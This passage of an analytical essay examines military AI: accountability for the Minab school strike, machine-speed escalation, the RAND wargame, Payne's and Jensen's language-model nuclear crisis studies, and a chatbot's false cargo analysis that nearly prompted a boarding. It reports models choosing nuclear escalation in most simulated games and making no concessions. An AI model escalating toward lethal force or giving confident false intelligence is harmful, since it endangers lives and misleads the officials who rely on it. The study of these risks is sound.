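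Outside pressure has achieved little. Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission then concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the compound. That doesn't mean the attackers knew it was a school, and the war crime the mission named was an indiscriminate attack. The State Department said it did not find the report credible. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth.

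This isn't a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense. No machine made a choice that its users couldn't have foreseen, and many people might fairly be held responsible: those who left the database uncorrected, cut the civilian-harm staff, ignored the alerts or set the pace of the campaign. Weak accountability for such strikes doesn't depend on AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts Minab in a series with two American strikes in Afghanistan. The first killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. The second killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, and the military punished nobody.

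AI does lengthen the chain of responsibility, which gives everyone in it someone else to blame. Some Central Command staff say they expected Maven to catch the error. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", although it has since added a feature that looks for this kind of inconsistency. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, spoke in general terms about how thorough its analysts are. When CNN asked why the inquiry was taking so long, an official said that the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to a report carried by KEYT.

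## Can machine speed take a crisis out of human control?

People approved the strike on the school in Minab, however hurried they were. Welingelichte Kringen, by contrast, warns about confrontations in which automatic counter-reactions happen without anyone having the chance to approve them.

The Economist gave a similar warning in December 2026. According to RBC's summary, *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist warned of the risk of wars that people won't be able to stop in time"), the magazine argued that robotic systems can decide faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies that use AI could escalate out of control. Daryo's *The Economist Warns of Uncontrollable Wars Fueled by Artificial Intelligence* reports that the magazine also compared AI's possible military effect with that of nuclear technology.

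Nobody has publicly documented such a clash, so the case for the claim depends on reasoning, simulations and a few near misses.

### How two automated systems could escalate

Suppose two rival navies, A and B, send uncrewed boats into a disputed strait. Both governments allow their boats to defend themselves, and both want to avoid killing anyone.

1. One of A's boats swerves to avoid a fishing net. B's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack, and B's nearest boat points its targeting radar at A's boat.
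2. A's software detects the radar. A targeting radar often means that a shot will follow, so A's boat fires.
3. B's other boats learn of the shot over their network and attack all of A's vessels within range. One of those vessels has a crew.
4. Officers on both sides read the first alert after a missile has already hit the crewed ship.

Every machine followed its programming, yet the deaths crossed a limit that both governments had wanted to respect. Erskine and Miller warn of this kind of unintended escalation between autonomous vehicles.

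Machine speed would not take a crisis out of human control unless the responses also escalated. Suppose that each response is 1.2 times as forceful as the move that provoked it, and that the political limit is ten times the force of the first incident. The 13th response crosses the limit. The two governments have 13 hours to intervene if the responses come an hour apart, but only 65 seconds if they come five seconds apart. If each response is instead 0.9 times as forceful as the move before it, the exchange dies out however fast the machines are.

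Even when both governments have ordered restraint, k can be above 1. Suppose each tells its system to answer with 90% of the force it detects, but the sensors overestimate that force by a third. Then k is 0.9 × 4/3, or 1.2. The sensor error causes the escalation here, and the exchange moves too fast for anyone to correct it.

Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* cites a Global Peace Index estimate that the time between detecting a target and attacking it has fallen from nearly a day to as little as five seconds in some systems. People can be much slower to stop an attack, even one they know is a mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American jets after misidentifying them as missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Investigators found that the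 battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report. In that time, two systems that responded every five seconds could have made nearly 60 moves.

Most weapons can't keep up that pace. A drone flying at 150 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 50 km, and fleets run out of missiles. The danger is greatest when the two forces are already within range of each other or fight with cyberattacks, which arrive almost instantly.

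### The flash crash

Writers usually compare a military crisis that escalates at machine speed to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. Some call the military version a "flash war".

According to the two US regulators that investigated, a fund had started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. As in the strait, each program did roughly what its designers intended.

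The comparison between a market crash and a military crisis is weakest on how the spiral ends. In 2010 the futures exchange's own software halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after it resumed. The exchange could stop everyone at once because all the traders had accepted its rules. No one has that authority over two opposing navies, and a navy that pauses alone may come under attack while it waits. Exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but deaths in a naval clash can't be undone.

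In other ways, war may be easier to control than a market. A weapon that shuts down usually makes a clash smaller, whereas trading programs that shut down during the crash made it worse because they had been among the buyers. A government can also limit its own system in advance without its rival's agreement. For example, it can let the system shoot down incoming drones but not attack the ship that launched them, though this means giving up a military option.

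### RAND's wargame

A wargame by the American research institute RAND suggests that governments might loosen such limits just when they need them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game. The human players managed a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could change how autonomously those systems operated.

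The players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar tactic in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. The other driver then has to swerve, but if both throw away their wheels, they crash. A government that switches its weapons to automatic in a crisis makes its threat more believable by giving up some of its ability to back down.

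The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a person might recognise that an enemy is holding its fire as a gesture, while a machine might detect only that the enemy's launchers are still loaded.

One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have escalated with slower, crewed forces. The people who run a wargame decide how its machines behave, so an unintended escalation may partly reflect their assumptions. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is more informative because they chose it themselves. Lin-Greenberg's teams, who held back after losing a drone, had half an hour to think and no machine that could respond before they did.

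### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These experiments test the models' judgment more than their speed.

The early simulations are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

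In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

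In 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike, the kind that could destroy the rival's cities. The models differed in how often they reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
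|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war is misleading. The model reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule had raised a less extreme choice. In one case, it had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

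No model chose any of the eight available actions that involved making a concession, in any game. When a model made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which tops out at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. The deadline only limited the number of turns, and the models went through the same reasoning steps on every turn, so the change isn't evidence that haste makes machines dangerous. The deadline meant that a losing position would soon become permanent, which created a last-chance motive that can also lead unhurried people to war. Payne adds that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of one from the other.

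### How much depends on the set-up?

Payne's games encouraged escalation in several ways. The models could win or lose, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and always made an action more aggressive. No human players went through the same games, so it's unclear whether people would have behaved differently.

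But the set-up doesn't explain everything. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This was the only one of the 21 games without nuclear use.

A larger study had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the wording and the country that the model was advising. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

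Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% comes from what the two studies counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If every choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of such games would include at least one. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from the way one side's escalation provokes the other's.

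Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. Only 43% of the escalation prompts produced the same answer in all five runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

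So the experiments are evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can depend on wording that should hardly matter, but they don't establish that language models are warlike in general. Such sensitivity to wording would be a serious flaw in an adviser, particularly if a leader asked once and took the answer as a considered judgment.

### Would a government let a machine decide?

Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system, but doesn't specify that a machine would make the decision.

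These commitments don't cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where automated responses are more likely. Competition could also push a reluctant government to automate. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes pressure to automate that armed forces don't necessarily welcome. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, worried about rivals whose machines' "decisions are bad, but they're faster".

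But a machine can bring a government close to using force without having the authority to decide. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began planning to act on the report, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

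The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were going to board the ship, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. The military discovered the error before the operation began.

One source said the report "almost started a war". That is a guess, since China might only have protested against a boarding. Even so, the incident is the best evidence so far that AI could help to start a conflict by accident, though machine speed had little to do with it. People wrote the report, circulated it and planned the operation. They also had enough time to find the mistake, which they would not have had if the response had been automated.

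More such reports seem likely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. Erskine and Miller warn that people tend to mistake a language model's fluent answers for reasoned judgment, when the model only predicts which words are likely to come next.

### Can faster analysis buy time?

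Faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide. Leaders have the warning time, minus the time needed to check the warning and carry out a response. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose checking the warning takes 12 minutes and launching a response takes 8, which leaves 10 minutes for the decision. Software that cut the checking to 2 minutes would leave 20. But if the rival used its own technology to attack with only 20 minutes' warning, leaders would again have only 10.

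Better analysis could also expose false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place. A machine that relied on the satellite data alone might have recommended a counter-attack, but one that quickly checked that data against other sensors might have given Petrov a better reason for doubt than his instinct.

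AI might also give much earlier warning of a war. Al Majalla suggests using it to look for rising prices, displacement, inflammatory rhetoric and local violence, so that mediators can act before fighting starts. Vision of Humanity also considers such tools promising, but fragmented and underfunded.

Finally, a government that can see its rival's forces has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first. But being watched this closely can frighten the rival. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that faster analysis of sensor data could convince states that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of the resulting paper, identifies the main danger as AI that encourages people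 to take extreme risks, and calls AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely. A system meant to expose false alarms could also produce them if an adversary hacked it or fed it false data, which many of the experts RAND consulted feared could happen even to a very capable system.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to think therefore depends largely on how governments use the minutes it saves. In the Iran war, the US military used faster targeting to attack more targets. That was an offensive campaign its leaders had already chosen, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a missile warning. It does suggest that leaders won't get extra time to think unless someone deliberately sets it aside. Peter Roberts, quoted in RUSI's *Autonomous weapons*, expects AI systems to make bad decisions as humans do, "just faster".

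### Do life-and-death decisions need time?

The Foreign Policy article's claim that decisions about life and death need a "moral time-space" is too strong as a rule for every use of force. Warships have for decades carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Al Majalla distinguishes between a system that intercepts an airborne object within a defined zone and one that labels a person a combatant because of their phone, movements or contacts. People can do most of the moral thinking about interception beforehand because they know roughly what the machine will encounter, but they can't do that for a person whose circumstances they will learn only at the time.

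More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Kennedy's advisers deliberated for days, and several who had first favoured air strikes came to support a blockade. But in 1914, a general European war still broke out about five weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. According to Al Majalla, a person has real control over a machine's recommendation only if they understand its basis, have independent information, know the system's limits and have a realistic chance to stop the attack. An officer who can check only the machine's own data is not much better off with an hour than with 20 seconds.

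The claim is most convincing for decisions that would start or widen a war. Leaders can't foresee every situation in which crossing a political limit might be justified, so they can't do all the thinking in advance. Except in a nuclear attack, a state will rarely lose its chance to respond by waiting a few hours.

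## Does AI make a war harder to end?

Evidence that machine speed makes escalation harder to control is not evidence that AI makes wars longer, because a clash can get out of control and still end quickly. Long wars can also stay below the worst levels of escalation. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four and a half years, although Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly and nobody has used a nuclear weapon.

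*Ghost in the Machine* quotes Paul Scharre's warning that widespread military AI could make it harder to "bring war to an end". The essay also predicts that wars between machines will be harder to end because of the human passions behind them. Whether AI would have this effect depends on why wars end.

### Why the fighting stops

If two governments are fighting because they disagree about who would win, the results of battles give them information that is harder to fake than prewar boasts about their armies. Each side revises its expectations until both would accept similar terms.

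Suppose A believes it has a 70% chance of taking a territory if it fights to the end, while B puts A's chance at 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points. In the bargaining model, if fighting on would cost each side 10% of the territory's value, they can settle once the gap falls below 20 points. If each month of fighting closes a fifth of the remaining gap, it is 24 points after one month and 19.2 after two, when a deal becomes possible.

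A deal can still fail if one side doesn't trust the other to keep it, which is called the commitment problem. Suppose a settlement is worth 0.6 to B if A honours it, but 0.2 if A rearms and attacks again. If B thinks these outcomes are equally likely, the settlement is worth 0.4 to B on average. If B values fighting on at 0.45, it will refuse the settlement, even if A's present leaders are sincere.

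The political scientist William Zartman argues that opponents negotiate seriously when they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both. They must also see talks as a possible way out. Whether they are in such a stalemate depends on what their leaders perceive, so a president who still expects a breakthrough next spring isn't in one, however many soldiers have died.

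The idea is hard to test because, once there is a peace deal, people are tempted to conclude that the stalemate must finally have hurt enough. Zartman recognised that pain can also strengthen people's resolve. In December 2026, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the American blockade "will only make us more determined", though he would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

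### How AI could prolong a war

Cheap weapons make a war easier to continue for much the same reason they make it easier to start. If A and B each lose only 5% by fighting on, their disagreement has to fall below 10 points before they can settle, which takes five months in the example instead of two. A stalemate that mostly destroys machines may also not hurt the two sides enough, in Zartman's terms, to make them negotiate.

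A war fought with machines in place of soldiers might not stay painless. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that killing people will remain the aim of such wars, because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. If Gartzke is right that opponents with no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead, people would soon be suffering again.

Drones can also save a weaker state from defeat. A Hoover Institution essay estimates that Ukraine uses about 10,000 small drones a day against Russian vehicles and soldiers. In May 2026, The Economist's *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice* argued that weaker states can now hold off stronger ones more easily, and that wars are easier to start than to end. Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* similarly expects war to become "easier to contemplate, but also easier to deadlock".

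Making a war harder to end isn't necessarily bad. Some wars are hard to end only because the country under attack has become hard to conquer. The war in Ukraine might have been very short if Russia had taken Kyiv in the first week, and few Ukrainians would object to drones for helping their country hold out.

Whether AI favours the weaker side is also disputed. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, AI strongly favours major powers, and that Russia and the United States have done badly because their militaries are obsolete and dysfunctional. If so, a major power that reformed its forces could win quickly, and the recent pattern of deadlock would be temporary.

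Software adds another difficulty because it changes faster than tanks or aircraft. When Ukraine learned to jam Russian drones, Russia began to build drones that needed no radio link. Each side can hope that its next update will break the deadlock, and what it learned about the enemy in March may be out of date by October. In the example, suppose new technology adds 3 points of disagreement every month, after the month's fighting has removed some of the old disagreement. Every row of the table starts with a gap of 30 points.

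| Cost to each side of fighting on | Share of the gap that a month of fighting removes | Points that new technology adds each month | Months until a deal is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 3 | Never |
| 5% | 50% | 3 | 3 |

In the fourth row, the gap shrinks towards 15 points and never reaches the 10 at which the two sides could settle. Either cheap fighting or constant innovation alone delays the deal by three months, but together they prevent it. The numbers are invented, and real governments would also get tired, change leaders or run out of money. But the example shows that a technology could have little effect on one war and a large effect on another where fighting was already cheap.

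Fast-changing software may also worsen the commitment problem, because it is hard to inspect. During a six-month ceasefire, Russia could add AI to many of its Molniya drones, and Ukraine might not find out until they flew.

### How AI could shorten a war

In the last row of the table, however, the fighting removes half of the disagreement each month, and A and B can settle after three months even though each side loses little by fighting and the technology keeps changing. AI could make a war easier to end in this way if it quickly showed which side was stronger.

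There is some reason to expect this. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarises a farewell essay by Shashank Joshi, The Economist's outgoing defence editor. A main theme of the essay is transparency, as more sensors and satellites and better networks leave armies with fewer places to hide. If both governments can see that an offensive is failing, they should find it harder to believe that the next one will succeed.

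But a war can depend on how much loss the other side will tolerate, and the sensors that locate tanks can't measure that. Another Hoover Institution essay cites Ho Chi Minh's prediction that his enemies would tire first even if they killed ten of his people for every one they lost. The essay concludes that advanced technology has brought tactical successes in Ukraine and the Middle East without breaking anyone's will to fight.

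Faster targeting could also use up weapons sooner, giving an army that runs out of missiles a reason to negotiate. This is most plausible for expensive missiles and interceptors, which take a long time to replace. It's much less plausible for small drones, since Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine could make nearly five million in 2025, or almost 14,000 a day, which is more than the Hoover estimate of how many it uses. Even when stocks run low, both sides may only pause the fighting to rebuild them.

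AI might also help a ceasefire last. Software can search drone footage and satellite images for troops or guns that have moved to places they shouldn't be, a use that *Can AI End the Ukraine/Russia War?* recommends. If each side knows the other can't cheat unnoticed, it has less reason to break the ceasefire first.

False alarms would be a problem. A system that checked 10,000 quiet scenes a day, wrongly flagged 1% of them, and caught nine of that day's ten real ceasefire violations would produce 109 alerts. People would have to check them all, and a government looking for an excuse to resume fighting could publish the 100 false ones.

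Detecting ceasefire violations doesn't stop them. After 2014, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used drones and cameras to watch the front in eastern Ukraine. They recorded more than 400,000 violations in 2017 alone, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The monitors could report violations but had no power to punish anyone. Better software would have improved their detection, which was already fairly good.

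AI may also help mediators find terms the public would accept. According to Vision of Humanity, a United Nations team has used it in mediation projects in countries including Libya and Yemen, where platforms such as Remesh can process answers from hundreds of people almost instantly. But a much smaller group of people decides whether to keep fighting, and Yemen's civil war escalated again in September 2026.

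### Three recent wars

The wars in Ukraine and Iran are the obvious evidence for the claim that AI makes wars harder to end. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a counterexample, because they fought with large numbers of drones and stopped after four days.

| | Russia and Ukraine | United States, Israel and Iran | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 February 2022 | 28 February 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
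| Situation in early December 2026 | Heavy fighting, no ceasefire | Blockade and limited strikes, talks stalled | Fighting stopped on 10 May 2025 |
| Deaths | Several hundred thousand soldiers, plus civilians | About 9,000 to 15,000 across the region | About 80 by the two governments' counts of their own dead |
| Drones and AI | Drones in huge numbers, some with AI guidance | AI-assisted American targeting, Iranian drones and missiles | Drone attacks by both sides, AI's role unclear |

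CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the war in Ukraine had killed up to 325,000 Russian soldiers and between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainian ones. With losses this high, it is hard to argue that drones have made the war too painless to end. If the two countries are in a stalemate, it is a very painful one, though the pain may not threaten Vladimir Putin.

The war in Ukraine better fits the idea that drones keep the weaker side from losing. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema magazine, 27 August 2026), John Arquilla writes that Ukraine's AI-assisted drones have helped to slow a much larger army. He writes that Russian troops have gained less ground per day than the British did at the Somme in 1916. Ukraine has more drones than trained operators, so one person often guides several drones and leaves the final approach to AI.

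AI may be helping to maintain the deadlock in Ukraine but didn't create it, since the deadlock began before most of the AI was in use. Joshi's essay, reposted as *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026), says that Turkish-made TB2 drones helped stop the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022, though artillery mattered more. Many kinds of smaller drone were in mass production only by 2024, after Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive had failed against minefields, trenches and artillery.

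Negotiations have produced little. Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). On 7 December the Kremlin said that no more talks were planned before the end of the year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled. On 4 December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on a common position. The European Commission then declared them "fully prepared for peace talks", according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

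Security guarantees are meant to solve the commitment problem, and so is the plan described in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026). The plan proposes separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security. "Snapback" usually means that sanctions return if the sanctioned side breaks a deal, which would add the penalty that the earlier monitors lacked.

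**Iran.** The main campaign lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. In that time Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government survived. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis.

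On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. By 7 December the talks had stalled. ABC News reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in March, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

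Arquilla sees the war as another failure of strategic bombing, the attempt to make a country give in by attacking its homeland from the air. He lists American campaigns that didn't achieve this, including those in Korea and Vietnam, and says air force generals hope AI will finally make it work. In the first weeks of the war, the United States hit about 500 targets a day, but Iran didn't give in. AI had sped up the destruction of targets, but earlier campaigns hadn't failed because they destroyed targets too slowly.

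This is a good argument against expecting AI to make wars short, but it isn't evidence that AI made this one longer, since the same bombing with slower targeting would probably have failed too. Arquilla's history is also somewhat one-sided. He says that the bombing of Iraqi cities and infrastructure in 1991 did little to help the ground invasion, but the wider air campaign battered the Iraqi army before that invasion began. He concedes that bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999.

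The blockade is a better example of a conflict that has become easy to continue. It had turned back 163 commercial ships by 3 December, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump boasted that day that the United States was succeeding "without even using major force" and could end the war very quickly. A president who believes this has little reason to compromise. But blockades are much older than AI, and this war has still been expensive. By November, the Pentagon had put its military cost at $48.3 billion. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, partly because of the war's effect on prices.

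Distrust is also an obstacle to ending the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 6 December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation midway, either by starting a war or by breaking an agreement. "There is no trust," he added. He has an interest in blaming Washington, but the war did begin during talks about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran would have this commitment problem even if the United States had not used AI in targeting.

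**India and Pakistan.** On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two disagree about how many. Both then used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fired back, and they agreed that afternoon to stop fighting.

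Drones may have helped by letting each government retaliate without sending pilots or soldiers across the border. But the drone attacks satisfied neither government, and the fighting was still intensifying on its last day. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States was pressing them to stop. Pakistan credited American mediation for the ceasefire, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly.

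India and Pakistan also stopped fighting while both claimed victory. This is compatible with the idea that fighting brings the two sides' expectations closer together, because that idea is about what each side expects from continuing. Two governments can disagree about who won the past four days and both conclude that a fifth would be too dangerous. They settled very little beyond ending the fighting. India had suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus river system after the Pahalgam attack, and it didn't restore the treaty when the fighting ended.

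### Separating AI from everything else

These three wars are too few, and differ in too many ways, to establish a pattern such as that drones prolong invasions but not border clashes. Russia is trying to take territory along a huge land front, and Ukraine gets weapons from richer allies. Iran can disrupt the world's oil supply from its own coast. India and Pakistan could each destroy the other's cities. Any of these differences, rather than software, might explain how long the fighting lasted.

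Older wars varied just as much in length. CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* lists several fairly brief conventional wars from the Cold War, including the 13-day war between India and Pakistan in 1971. But Iran and Iraq fought for eight years in the 1980s. In *The Age of Forever Wars*, Freedman (2025) draws on Vietnam and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan to argue that armed forces should plan for long wars even when they hope for short ones.

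Drones and AI are also easy to confuse. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, so the effects of cheap mass production would largely remain without AI. Joshi warns against crediting a weapon with advantages that come from the whole system around it. A drone at the front depends on satellites, factories, artillery and people who can repair it.

Comparisons within one war would be more informative. Researchers could compare parts of the Ukrainian front before and after AI-guided drones arrived, although commanders probably send their best equipment where the fighting is hardest. Even a reliable result wouldn't show whether AI makes the war harder to end. Drones that halved the speed of a Russian advance might shorten the war by convincing Moscow that it couldn't win, or prolong it by giving Kyiv hope of recovering what it had lost.

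## Does just war theory need to change?

The Foreign Policy article calls for changes to just war theory, although AI could make unjust wars more common even if the theory is sound. According to Glavcom, the article proposes keeping the just war tradition but adapting it to wars that governments fight through intermediaries. It calls for rebalancing the costs and benefits of using force and tying actions more closely to their consequences. Welingelichte Kringen adds that governments should not let efficiency become the main standard for decisions about lethal force.

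These are aims more than rules, and "rebalance" could mean several things. It could mean giving less weight to the lives of the attacker's soldiers, which would cancel the advantage of safer weapons, but few people would accept that. More plausibly, it means that leaders should give full weight to losses that are easy to overlook when few of their own soldiers are at risk, such as foreign deaths and the risk of a wider war. The traditional test of proportionality already covers those losses, so a leader who leaves them out is misapplying it.

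One way to tell whether a proposal revises just war theory or only improves its enforcement is to ask if it would change the verdict on any war or attack that someone had judged honestly by the old criteria. If it wouldn't, the people who apply the theory are at fault, not the theory.

### Which criteria does AI strain?

The critics expect the most trouble with the requirement that war be a last resort. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, which Stimson quotes, requires that all other means of ending an aggression have proved "impractical or ineffective". This condition does not depend on the attacker's own losses, so if talks might still work, a government must not attack, whether it expects to lose 5,000 soldiers or none.

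However, another round of talks is nearly always possible, so some philosophers treat last resort as a comparison, in which war is permissible once it is the least harmful means that would work. Suppose sanctions would end an occupation but cause 3,000 deaths through shortages, while an invasion would kill 2,000 people in the occupying country and 2,000 of the invading troops. Sanctions would do less harm. If machines replaced all the invading troops, the invasion would kill 2,000 people and become the better option. In this case, safer weapons make war permissible sooner, even when the rule is applied correctly. But the estimate of 2,000 deaths will be too low if Gartzke is right that enemies with no soldiers to shoot at turn to civilians.

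A reasonable prospect of success seems the criterion best suited to software because it requires a forecast. Renic fears that AI will stifle the moral and political wisdom that such decisions need. Part of the difficulty is that a forecast could correctly predict which targets will be destroyed and still be wrong about whether the war will succeed. In the war on Iran, American forces destroyed thousands of targets without making Iran give in.

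Just war theory has one proportionality test for a single attack and another for a whole war. A long campaign of small strikes can escape the second test because nobody ever decides to start a war.

Suppose each strike on an enemy commander kills two civilians on average, and officers expect it to prevent attacks that would have killed three. After 100 strikes, the military believes it has saved a net 100 lives. But if the enemy quickly replaces half of those commanders, and the strikes that killed them prevent nothing, the campaign has prevented 150 deaths and caused 200. The officers' estimates for individual strikes were also wrong, but the mistake is hard to see in any one of them. Faster targeting makes this worse because officers can approve more strikes one at a time before anyone adds up the results.

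Existing just war theory can deal with this. Stimson insists that the criteria must "remain operative throughout action", so a government should reapply them to the whole war as the strikes accumulate.

The criterion of distinction raises the question of whether a machine can follow a rule without judgment. The Washington Examiner column bases its demand for human judgment on just war theory. But that requirement is hard to derive from the traditional criterion, which doesn't specify who must identify the civilians. Adding it would revise the theory, though perhaps for the better.

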